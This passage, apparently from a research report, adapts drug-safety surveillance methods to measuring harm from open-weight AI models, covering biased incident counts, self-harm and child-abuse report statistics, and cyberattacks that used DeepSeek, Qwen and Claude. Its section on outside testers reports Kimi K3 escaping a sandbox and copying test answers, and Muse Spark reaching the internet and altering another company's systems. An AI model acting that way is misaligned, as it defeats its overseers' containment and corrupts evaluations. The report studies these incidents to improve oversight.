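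Growing use can't explain this, since largely the same patients were taking the drug. A change of inactive ingredients is also unlikely to have made the tablets 2,000 times as harmful. Many patients probably had real symptoms, such as tiredness, that they would otherwise have attributed to their illness or to ordinary life. A few may have reacted to the new tablets or needed a different dose, but they would have been hard to identify among so many reports of the symptoms shown on television.

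The FDA approved dabigatran, a blood thinner, in October 2010. By the end of 2012 it had 20,980 reports, the third-highest total among the 62 drugs in Hoffman and colleagues' study, although many of the others had been on sale for years longer. Many reports of serious bleeding raised the question of whether dabigatran was more dangerous than warfarin, the older drug it was meant to replace. In *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding*, Southworth, Reichman and Unger (2013), who worked at the FDA, used insurance and administrative records to compare new users of the two drugs. Per 100,000 days of treatment, they found 1.6 cases of stomach or bowel bleeding with dabigatran and 3.5 with warfarin. For bleeding in the skull, the rates were 0.8 and 2.4.

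They considered the dabigatran reports an example of stimulated reporting. Bleeding on a new drug was news, while doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding. But their comparison included only 24 bleeds on dabigatran and did not adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. *Cardiovascular, Bleeding, and Mortality Risks in Elderly Medicare Patients* (Graham and colleagues, 2015), a study of about 134,000 people, did adjust for them. Dabigatran again caused much less bleeding in the skull than warfarin, but about 28% more major bleeding in the stomach and bowel.

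The reports were therefore a poor guide to whether dabigatran was less safe overall than warfarin, but they were more useful for judging whether doctors could use dabigatran more safely. The bleeding was real, and some of it may have been avoidable. ISMP's *QuarterWatch* (2014), from an American non-profit that works on medication safety, argued that the United States could substantially reduce the bleeding by approving a lower dose and a blood test to identify patients whose dose needed adjusting.

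Publicity misleads most when the symptom is common, the story tells people what to look for, and nobody can check the cause. New reports are more likely to reveal harm that had gone unreported when they contain evidence that predates the story, such as a dated medical record or a saved conversation. Sorting reports by when the harm happened, rather than when the report arrived, would help separate a backlog of old cases from an increase in new ones.

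If reports about exactly the same downloaded file of an open-weight model suddenly increase, the model itself has not got worse, so the increase must come from more use, different use, different software around the model or a greater willingness to report. This conclusion is possible only if the reports identify the file.

### Separating harm from use

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that a count of AI incidents mixes three things, which can be written as a product:

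reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms reported

Suppose use of a model triples, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and publicity doubles the share of harms that people report. The number of reports then triples (3 × ½ × 2), although the model has become safer to use.

To avoid this confusion, they begin with a precise question about who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. They then estimate total harm and exposure separately for two periods and divide one by the other. The best evidence is a direct measurement, such as compulsory crash reports. Failing that, they combine partial sources or ask experts for a plausible range. If the range covers more than a hundredfold difference, they decline to give an estimate. Otherwise, the two trends place the harm in one of four categories:

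| Trajectory | Harm per unit of exposure | Exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or level | Urgent investigation, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Falling or level | Rising | Keep monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Rising or level | Falling | Protect the people still affected |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or level | Continue what is working |

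Mengesha and colleagues' clearest example is self-driving cars. Companies reported 537 crashes to the American road safety regulator in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but they estimate that the distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles. Reported crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4, and Mengesha and colleagues classify the harm as mitigating. The 2025 mileage depends on one company's announcements and two estimates of its market share. Using only the estimate that implies fewer miles would give a rate of about 7.5, still lower than in 2024.

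The categories describe direction, not size, so a harm classed as mitigating can still be large and growing. Comparing two periods removes reporting bias only if the same share of harms is reported in both, and publicity can change that share.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues also asked how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for matching entries and estimate how many harms each described. They also searched a similar collection run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and made their own estimate from usage data.

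| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms attributed to those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 5,000–55,000 times |
| Matching entries in the OECD collection | 8 | 77 | About 10 times |
| Harms in the OECD collection, without duplicates and general articles | 1 | 4 | 4 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

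The increase in the second row comes almost entirely from two of the 12 entries. One covered a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covered an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. Only six of the 12 entries described individual people, and three described safety tests. The database used the same format for a statement about a large population as for a death, and the software added them together.

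The last row is based on OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this rate to an estimated 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots in January 2024, rising to 243 million by December 2025. That gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They also used OpenAI's data to estimate that the chatbot responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Total harm rose by a factor of 1.7 while the number of these conversations tripled, so harm per conversation fell by almost half. They classify this as mitigating, with a weight of 59%, against 10% for escalating and 32% for no clear classification.

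The total of 4 million is very uncertain and probably too high, because it applies OpenAI's response rates to every relevant conversation, while OpenAI measured them on conversations it described as challenging. The finding that chatbots became safer also depends almost entirely on OpenAI's figures about its own models. The calculation multiplies exposure by the rate of bad responses to estimate harm, so dividing harm by exposure gives back an average of OpenAI's rates. If other chatbots improved less, the real trend could be different. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that character chatbots, which are popular with teenagers, may need a separate analysis.

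The same method would not work for downloaded models, because it estimates the number of users partly from visits to chatbot websites and uses response rates from a company that hosts its own models.

The framework has more trouble with deliberate harm, because attackers hide what they do and most failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify deepfake scams or AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. Their main source on cyberattacks recorded 117 breaches at large firms in one year and 50 in the next, while breaches in the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They think the apparent fall at large firms was probably due to chance and a change in which organisations contributed data.

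### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

Abraham and colleagues tried to adjust for both use and publicity in their analysis of deepfakes. The AI Incident Database contained 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, almost all of them after 2022. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so they estimated use from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can bookmark projects by "starring" them. They added up the stars for eight popular deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every 24 months. To represent publicity, they used monthly Google searches for "deepfake".

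They fitted an equation to predict each month's incidents, where t is time and the other letters are numbers estimated from the data:

log(expected incidents) = log(exposure) + α + β₁t + β₂t² + β₃ × search interest

The equation predicts 88% more incidents when search interest rises by one standard deviation. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect (p = 0.12), but it suggests that publicity may have a large effect. Abraham and colleagues treat incidents above the equation's prediction as a measure of adjusted risk. This measure rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and averaged higher over the remaining 43 months.

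That date is doubtful. They link it to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both appeared in 2023. When they reran the analysis to test its assumptions, a version with the same 24-month half-life put the main change in September 2021. Another problem is that the equation includes a time trend, which absorbs some of the growth in deepfake harm before the adjusted risk is calculated. The adjusted risk is therefore a departure from the trend, not a rate of harm per use.

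GitHub stars are a reasonable sign of when deepfake tools became easy to obtain, but a poor measure of how much people use them. Someone who makes a fake image with a phone app may never see the code behind it. People may also star a tool without ever running it, or make thousands of images without starring anything. The eight projects leave out tools shared elsewhere. Stars probably increase when a tool is in the news, so the measures of exposure and publicity overlap. The equation also assumes that twice as many stars mean twice as many incidents, other things being equal, which nobody has established.

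The choice of proxy for use affects the conclusion. Between February and September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period. Yet the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average, because the number of stars had also grown. Abraham and colleagues say it is unclear whether deepfakes had become less risky per use or the number of stars had grown faster than the number of incidents.

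They also compared adjusted risk in the three months before and after 22 events, such as new laws and platform policies. The risk fell significantly after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020, and they conclude that action by platforms can work. But the database was recording about 0.3 incidents a month at the time, so a three-month window would contain about one. Unlike Hoffman and colleagues in their study of drug alerts, they did not test sham dates, so it is hard to know how often an ordinary month would have produced a similar fall.

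### The surge in reports to a child-protection hotline

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which receives American technology companies' reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Amazon's AI division sent about 1.1 million (73%) of the 2025 reports. It scanned data for training its models and reported files that appeared to match known abuse images.

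Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains how the public came to misunderstand AI-related reports to NCMEC. In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 of them in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of these reports, and later said that none involved AI-generated material. The reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for anything from a newly generated image to an old photograph in a training set. The newspaper published a correction the next day, as Techdirt notes, but the correction still described the reports as AI-generated material and attempts to create it. In September, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) gave its own first-half figures, which had risen from 6,835 reports to 440,419. The explanation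 became public only in January 2026, after a Bloomberg investigation.

Many of Amazon's reports may not have involved abuse images. A company spokesperson says in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) that Amazon deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, which produced a high percentage of false positives. The reports also contained no information that police could use to find an offender or a victim.

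NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the other reports from 2025:

| What the report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Abuse images in training data, from companies other than Amazon | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse images | Over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate them with uploaded images and text prompts | Over 30,000 |
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without text prompts | Over 145,000 |
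| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | About 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | Over 133,000 |

These add up to about 330,000, somewhat fewer than the roughly 400,000 reports left after excluding Amazon's. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) compared that 400,000 with the 4,700 reports from 2023. Excluding Amazon makes the comparison fairer, but 2023 is still a weak baseline because companies could not mark files as AI-generated on the form until October of that year. The reports are also not counts of victims or images, and many do not establish what part AI played, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026).

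The problem is substantial. More than 182,000 reports in 2025 involved people possessing, making or altering AI-generated abuse images, or trying to. Pfefferkorn, writing before NCMEC published the breakdown, had thought such reports were "very low-volume". Companies also seem to miss a lot of this material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 files as AI-generated, while the companies had marked only about 11,000. One source inflated the hotline's figures with far too many reports, while the others labelled too few files correctly.

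A sudden increase in reports can also make the count more accurate. The REPORT Act of 2024 required platforms to report child sex trafficking, and their reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC regards the new figure as more realistic. That is plausible because reporting became mandatory, but the two totals do not measure how much trafficking itself increased.

Comparisons with 2026 will also be difficult. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that Amazon's reports improved significantly in the first months of 2026, so a fall in the total could simply reflect Amazon's new procedures. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, counts images that it has found and assessed. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the charity counted 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 and 4,512 in all of 2025. Amazon's scanning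 could not have inflated that count in the same way, although the count still depends on how hard the charity's analysts look.

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports on all subjects in 2025. Companies sent over 99% of them, and five companies sent more than three quarters. When someone generates abuse images on a private computer with an open-weight model, no one reports them unless a platform detects the images or another person finds them. If offenders moved from hosted services to downloaded models, the number of reports could fall while the number of images grew.

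## Case reports of harm from open-weight models and how each came to light

Counts of reports can be very misleading, so individual cases deserve close attention. A single case can show that a harm happens and, if someone kept the right evidence, which product was involved, but it can't show how common the harm is.

### Judging a single case

When drug safety assessors judge whether a drug caused an injury, they look at the timing, other possible causes, and what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug or took it again. The Naranjo scale, a ten-question form from 1981, turns the answers into points. A total of 9 or more makes the drug a definite cause, 5 to 8 a probable one, 1 to 4 a possible one, and 0 or less a doubtful one. Five of the questions have a fairly natural counterpart for a downloaded model:

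| Question about the drug | Points | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Did the injury follow the drug? | Yes +2, no −1 | Does a dated log place the output before the injury? |
| Could something else have caused it? | Yes −1, no +2 | Could the prompt, the surrounding software or other advice explain it? |
| Did it ease when the patient stopped? | Yes +1 | Does the failure disappear when an analyst substitutes another model? |
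| Did it return when she took the drug again? | Yes +2, no −1 | Does the same file fail again on the same input? |
| Is the reaction already well documented? | Yes +1 | Have other people had the same failure from this model? |

Suppose a woman's heel tendon starts to hurt after she takes a quinolone antibiotic. The case scores 2 for timing and 1 because the reaction is well known. If the pain eases when she stops taking the drug and nothing else explains it, the case scores another 3, and the total of 6 makes the drug a probable cause. If she had also just taken up running, the total would be 3 and the drug only a possible cause.

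With AI, an assessor has to judge separately whether the model produced the output and whether the output led to the injury. Re-running the downloaded model tests only whether it produces the output. An analyst can also run the base model to check whether fine-tuning caused the fault.

A language model's output is usually partly random, so a developer that tries a prompt a few times and sees nothing wrong has not refuted the complaint. If a model gives a dangerous answer in a fraction r of runs, the chance of seeing that answer at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is 1%, an analyst has only an 18% chance of seeing it in 20 runs and needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance.

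The assessor has to judge whether the output led to the injury from the timing and other possible causes, such as whether the person had already read the same advice elsewhere.

### Would the harm have happened with another tool?

In a case of deliberate misuse, an assessor may be sure that a model helped and still not know whether its release made any difference, because the attacker might have done the same thing with another model or without AI. Measuring the effect of the release would require comparing the harm that occurred with the harm that would have occurred without the release, and nobody can observe the latter.

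Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, discusses a hack in which the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 supplied much of the technical skill the attacker seemed to lack. It argues that the attacker could now automate the work just as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on a private machine. If so, losing access to either kind of model alone might not have stopped this attacker.

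Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for malicious tasks and tested the result. It released the model after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe this test in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* and object that the standard shifts as new models are released. Ten developers in a row could each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last and correctly conclude that their own release had made little difference, even though the ten releases together had made a large one.

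A substitute may also cost more. Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike considers the budget for tokens (the units of text a model processes) the main barrier to scaling up AI-run intrusions. A model that is cheap to run could therefore lead to more attacks even if it is no more capable than its competitors.

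### Malware that used a Qwen model

On 10 July 2025, people reported suspicious emails to CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team. The emails impersonated ministry officials and targeted government bodies, according to The Hacker News (2025). They carried malware called LAMEHUG, which used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct to generate commands. CERT-UA published its findings on 17 July.

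The LameHug malware accessed Qwen through Hugging Face's hosted service instead of containing the model itself, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*. Such a request normally has to name a model, so analysts could probably identify Qwen from the malware's code. CERT-UA's alert, quoted in Security Affairs' *LameHug*, links the attack to the Russian hacking group APT28 with "a moderate level of confidence".

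The people who reported the emails noticed something suspicious and knew whom to tell, but they didn't need to know that AI was involved. Specialists then found that the malware used AI and identified the model. This is a promising way to avoid the weakest steps of the reporting chain, though it is unclear whether anyone told Alibaba before the findings became public.

Qwen probably contributed little to the attack. LAMEHUG gave the model prewritten task descriptions, so the attackers could presumably have written the commands themselves.

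### Attackers who exposed their own records

In 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, learned of a hacking campaign because the hacker's software had accidentally made the hacker's working files public. The software was an agent, a program that lets a model carry out tasks on a computer, and the Chinese-speaking hacker was running it with a DeepSeek model. The files included target lists, settings and session logs, and Unit 42 used them to identify DeepSeek as the model behind the automated attacks.

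The hacker tried to break into more than 460 targets. Unit 42 confirmed that the hacker had stolen data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems, using conventional methods rather than the agent. According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), from a security centre at the University of Texas, the automated attacks failed because of ordinary security settings on the targets.

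The confirmed thefts would therefore probably have happened without DeepSeek. But the hacker also used it to filter news of software flaws, which may have helped indirectly. A report that recorded only "DeepSeek" and "three organisations robbed" would be misleading about the model's role.

The recovered session took place on 7 May. Unit 42's report came out twelve weeks later, on 30 July, according to *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026).

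Although DeepSeek publishes its weights, this hacker used the company's own hosted service, so DeepSeek could have seen the requests. Unit 42 does not say whether DeepSeek noticed them or whether anyone told the company. OpenAI is the only developer known to have detected the hacker, which it did by monitoring a closed model. Before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI's systems had refused requests that broke its rules and disabled an account that the company believes was linked to the campaign.

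Unit 42 thinks controls of this kind probably led the hacker to choose DeepSeek. OpenAI's refusals support that explanation, but the other evidence is thin. The surviving records from Anthropic's Claude Code show little more than connection tests, and no chat logs from OpenAI's Codex survived. Unit 42 also says the limited use of these tools is consistent with someone comparing products.

CrowdStrike studied four more hacking groups that had left their AI infrastructure open to anyone on the web. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises an article in WIRED, puts the attacks between May and August 2026. CrowdStrike published its findings on 21 October, at least seven weeks after the last attack. The groups mostly used versions of Claude, a closed model, along with versions of DeepSeek. DeepSeek did not immediately respond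 to WIRED's request for comment.

One of these groups compromised at least 15 Argentine health care organisations, and CrowdStrike has evidence that it stole medical records from at least one. The group used two Claude models together with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so even a complete record of the attack might not show which model was necessary. According to CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers, the four groups used no new methods of breaking in. AI let them exploit common, preventable security failings quickly and in volume.

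Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes similar research by Talos, a security team at Cisco, based on AI records that hackers had accidentally put online. Those hackers used mostly closed models. But the records included prompt histories from programs such as Claude Code and Gemini, so the sample could easily miss people who run downloaded models in other software.

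### A campaign discovered while it was under way

CrowdStrike also carries out active surveillance, using analysts called threat hunters who search for intruders. Beginning on 17 October 2026, they saw attacks by a group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China. CrowdStrike published its findings 12 days later, on 29 October.

Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations, and that CrowdStrike confirmed it had been active inside nine of them. The group also carried out extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries. These findings come from CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks, and no government or victim has confirmed them.

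The attackers' controller, the computer that ran their agents, intermittently exposed transcripts of the agents' work. Even with some of these transcripts, CrowdStrike could not identify every model. It named DeepSeek as the main one, but its *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes the other only as "another commercial LLM". In one intrusion, the planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens, so the price of running a model could matter a great deal to such a group.

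TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, could not always identify the model either, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). The firm found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. This bears on whether the attacks would have happened anyway but doesn't settle it, because the comparison has no control group of hackers who went without AI. It also can't separate the effect of open-weight models from that of AI in general.

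### Failures found by outside testers

Testers can discover dangerous behaviour before it harms anyone, and they already know which model they are testing. On 7 August 2026, the American company Frontier Security announced that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to restrict its internet access, and had then obtained the answers to the test. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Frontier conducted the test independently, using free software from the UK AI Security Institute, and that Kimi K3 did not try to breach other companies' websites.

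Frontier argued that Kimi K3 lacked adequate safeguards, while the institute blamed the test environment's configuration. Moonshot declined to comment to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 (*Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？*, 2026).

Both explanations could be right. Kimi K3 needed a gap in the environment to get out, but another model might not have used it. Because the weights are public, other researchers can test this by closing the gap and seeing whether Kimi K3 looks for another, or by leaving it open and running other models.

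MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, points out that closed models have behaved similarly. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet after the testing firm Irregular misconfigured a test, then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed that incident itself. The comparison suggests that open weights did not cause Kimi K3's behaviour, although they make it harder for Moonshot to correct copies already in use.

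The OECD's incident collection, which draws on press coverage, also includes the Kimi K3 incident. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) correctly notes that the incident caused no direct harm, but wrongly places the tests in the UK, apparently because the sandbox software came from there. Press monitoring can publicize a case that someone else has found, but it can also introduce errors.

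Irregular has also tested GLM-5.3, a model from Z.AI, which helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an openly available model. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions. These results concern what somebody could do with the model and are not evidence that anyone has done it.

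### Applications, forums and abuse images

Researchers can also start from a suspicious product and work back to the model. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched seven directories of AI tools and identified 188 web applications and 543 models that they ran on. They found that 173 of the models were uncensored, meaning they lacked proper safeguards against harmful content, and traced these to 98 open-source models. This led them to 52 applications, whose uses included sexual role-play and writing malicious code.

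Running every model on Hugging Face would have taken too long, so Lin and colleagues used the hub's records of how models are related. A derivative made by training an uncensored model on harmful text is probably uncensored too. The researchers used software to apply this rule to thousands of models, and all 84 that they then checked were uncensored.

Lin and colleagues say that Hugging Face acted against uncensored models only after users reported them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a later study, tracks thousands of these models and their copies and identifies applications that use them, including tools for generating malware. This method can link an application to its base model without a complaint, provided that people who upload derivatives record which model each one came from, but it does not establish that a particular application has hurt anyone.

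Evidence from online forums is usually weaker. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes a case found by the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit that monitors extremists online. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bomb attack in the United States. The claim is worth passing to the police, but nobody could assess a model's role from it, because it doesn't identify the model and the person may have been boasting.

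According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. That finding concerns a whole class of models, and an analyst may be unable to tell from a single image which modified model produced it. The analyst may also be unable to test the suspected models because of the legal risk of generating such images. The analyst can still have the image taken down, but may have nothing specific to tell a developer.

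### Routes to discovery and the cases they miss

| Route | Case | How investigators identified the model | Time to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of suspicious emails | LAMEHUG | Probably from the malware's request to Hugging Face | 7 days after the first reports |
| Records exposed by an attacker | Unit 42's DeepSeek case | Settings and session logs | 12 weeks after the recovered session |
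| Records exposed by attackers | CrowdStrike's four groups | Open web servers | At least 7 weeks after the attacks |
| Threat hunting | Vapor Panda | DeepSeek named, second model unconfirmed | 12 days after the first attacks seen |
| Outside testing | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 | The testers chose the model | No attack to date it from |
| Searches of directories and hubs | Uncensored applications | Links between applications, models and datasets | No single starting date |
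| Monitoring of extremist forums | Chat room claim | Not identified | Unknown |

No developer of an open-weight model is known to have first learned of the harm in these cases through its own reporting channel. That may partly reflect what gets published, since a developer could deal with a complaint without ever mentioning it, while security companies have a commercial reason to publicise what they find.

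These cases came to light because specialists were looking, so they show how harms can be discovered, but not how common the harms are or which models attackers prefer. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 attackers, 500 use hosted models and 500 run downloaded ones. If investigators discover 4% of the first group and 0.4% of the second, they will publish 20 cases involving hosted models and two involving downloaded ones. Someone who read only the published cases would think that 91% of attackers used hosted models, when the true figure is half.

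The reported cases probably have a bias of this kind. In both LAMEHUG and Unit 42's case, the attackers used an open-weight model through a hosted service, so another company could see their requests. An attacker who ran the same model on a private machine without exposing the logs would have been harder to catch, and the model would have been harder to identify.

The investigators' interests also affect what they find. Security companies look for intrusions into organisations, and the victims here are mostly governments, businesses and health care providers. None of these cases began with a user who received a dangerous answer from a downloaded model, or with a job applicant whom such a model unfairly rejected. Those harms may be rare, or they may be missing here because none of these investigators was looking for them.

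## Measuring the spread and use of released models without waiting for reports

To estimate how common a harm is, researchers need a measure of exposure that includes everyone who uses a model without incident. Medical researchers get this information from records kept for other reasons, such as paying for prescriptions. They can also use these records to find harms that nobody reported.

### How medicine finds a denominator

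In 2007 Congress required the FDA to set up active surveillance of drug risks. The resulting system, Sentinel, relies mainly on insurance claims. When an insured American collects a prescription or sees a doctor, the insurer receives a bill that names the drug or the diagnosis. The insurer also has a list of its members, so researchers can count the people who took a drug and stayed well. FDA researchers used such records to compare bleeding in patients taking dabigatran and patients taking warfarin.

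By October 2025 the network had data on 405 million patients with both medical and drug coverage, according to the Sentinel Initiative. That is more than the population of the United States, partly because the data go back to 2000 and partly because a person who changes insurer may appear twice. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by counting time instead of people. Someone covered by one insurer for two years and another for three contributes five person-years, even if nobody realises they are the same person. The network holds 1.5 billion person-years.

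The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describes how the FDA followed up a single case report of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with nadolol, a beta-blocker, for a benign growth of blood vessels. The FDA used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers, why they took them, and how often their blood sugar dropped. It then approved new label warnings about the risk to children and to people who can't describe their symptoms.

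Sentinel can also provide evidence that a suspected harm is not a problem, which an absence of reports can't do. In 17 studies between 2022 and 2024, Sentinel's results helped the FDA conclude that it did not need to act.

The network has been less productive at finding new dangers. The FDA now searches it for unsuspected harms of widely used new drugs, but the results have mostly matched what clinical trials had already shown. Two searches produced statistically significant alerts, and the FDA closed both without further evaluation. Insurance claims contain little clinical detail, and a person who never sees a doctor about a symptom produces no claim. *The FDA Sentinel Real World Evidence Data Enterprise (RWE-DE)* (2024) describes a newer part of the network that links claims to health records and has 21 million people in its commercial section.

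The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which researchers have used to measure underreporting to VAERS, uses the patients of 11 healthcare organisations as its denominator. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) names data that follow a defined and countable population over time as a critical element of a successful system. Every week, researchers compare how often certain events follow a new vaccine with how often they occur in a comparison group, according to CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)*. This monitoring began in 2005 and covered about 8.8 million people a year (CDC, *Rapid Cycle Analysis*, archived page).

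Testing every week makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, repeated on fresh data for 52 weeks, would produce at least one false alarm 93% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵²). Weekly tests on accumulating data overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Researchers therefore need a stricter limit for each test. If the result for a vaccine crosses that limit, CDC does further analyses to see whether the vaccine is responsible.

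In 2008 this method revealed an increase in fever seizures among toddlers who had received a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Vaccine Safety Datalink Relies on EHR Data From Integrated Health Systems*. Fevers from many causes can trigger seizures in toddlers, so a doctor who saw one case would have had little reason to blame the vaccine, and the increase showed up only in a comparison of rates.

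Such rates may soon matter more. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes a US plan to update vaccine monitoring and reimburse doctors who report suspected side effects. If the payments work, reports will rise whether or not vaccines cause more harm.

Prescription-event monitoring, a method for newly licensed drugs, gets its denominator from a central service that processes prescriptions. Researchers identify patients who received the drug and send their family doctors a short questionnaire. *Prescription-Event Monitoring* (2007) explains that doctors record all events, including those they don't connect with the drug. A doctor would probably never report a broken leg to a drug regulator, but will write it on the form. If patients on a new drug break unusually many bones, perhaps because it makes them dizzy, the researchers can find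 out without anyone suspecting the drug first. Doctors still have to notice the events and return the forms.

### What is missing for released models

A hub's download records don't show how much a model is used, because a user only has to download it once. One download may lead to a single experiment or to years of daily use, and the records look the same in both cases. Prescription records give better evidence of continued use, because a patient who keeps taking a drug has to keep collecting it, and each collection adds a dated record.

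The medical systems also connect exposure to outcome. The Datalink records both the vaccination and the seizure, but nobody routinely records both a person's use of a downloaded model and what happened to them afterwards. The closest equivalent would be the records of an organisation that applies a model to a known list of people. For example, an employer that screens job applicants with an open-weight model may have a record of every applicant, the model version and the decision. An investigator with access to those records could look for discrimination even if no applicant had complained.

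For most other uses, researchers would have to combine partial sources:

| Source | What it shows | Who holds it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub downloads | How often people fetch a model | The hub, which publishes rougher totals | Whether anyone runs it, and copies passed on elsewhere |
| Derivation records | Which base model an uploader declares | The hub, usually in public | False or missing declarations, private derivatives |
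| Public code | Which applications name a model | Code-sharing sites such as GitHub | Private code, the number of users |
| Host logs | Prompts, outputs and the model used | Cloud and application companies | Models on users' own machines, later consequences |
| Scans for exposed servers | Models on servers that answer strangers | Whoever runs the scan | Computers closed to outside connections |
| Watermarks and fingerprints | Where an output or a file came from | Whoever has the output or file and a way to test it | Outputs nobody shares, marks that no longer work |

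None of these sources covers a model that somebody runs privately, on an offline computer, without sharing the results.

### Hub downloads and derivatives

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. The team included Hugging Face staff and used internal data that are more precise than the public figures.

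Raw download counts can be misleading because software may fetch a model automatically without anyone using it. One popular program downloads a small, older model in its routine code tests. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models, which still accounted for 97.6% of downloads. For many analyses they also ignored downloads of any model more than a year old, reasoning that by then most people have moved on to better models while automated downloads continue.

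The one-year limit suits a study of popularity better than a study of harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.x, a family of image models from 2022, is still among the models people commonly use for deepfakes. The limit excludes recent downloads of the original files, but the year starts again for each new upload of the same model. A repository named stable-diffusion-v1-5 had the second-most downloads among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, with 2.4% of the total.

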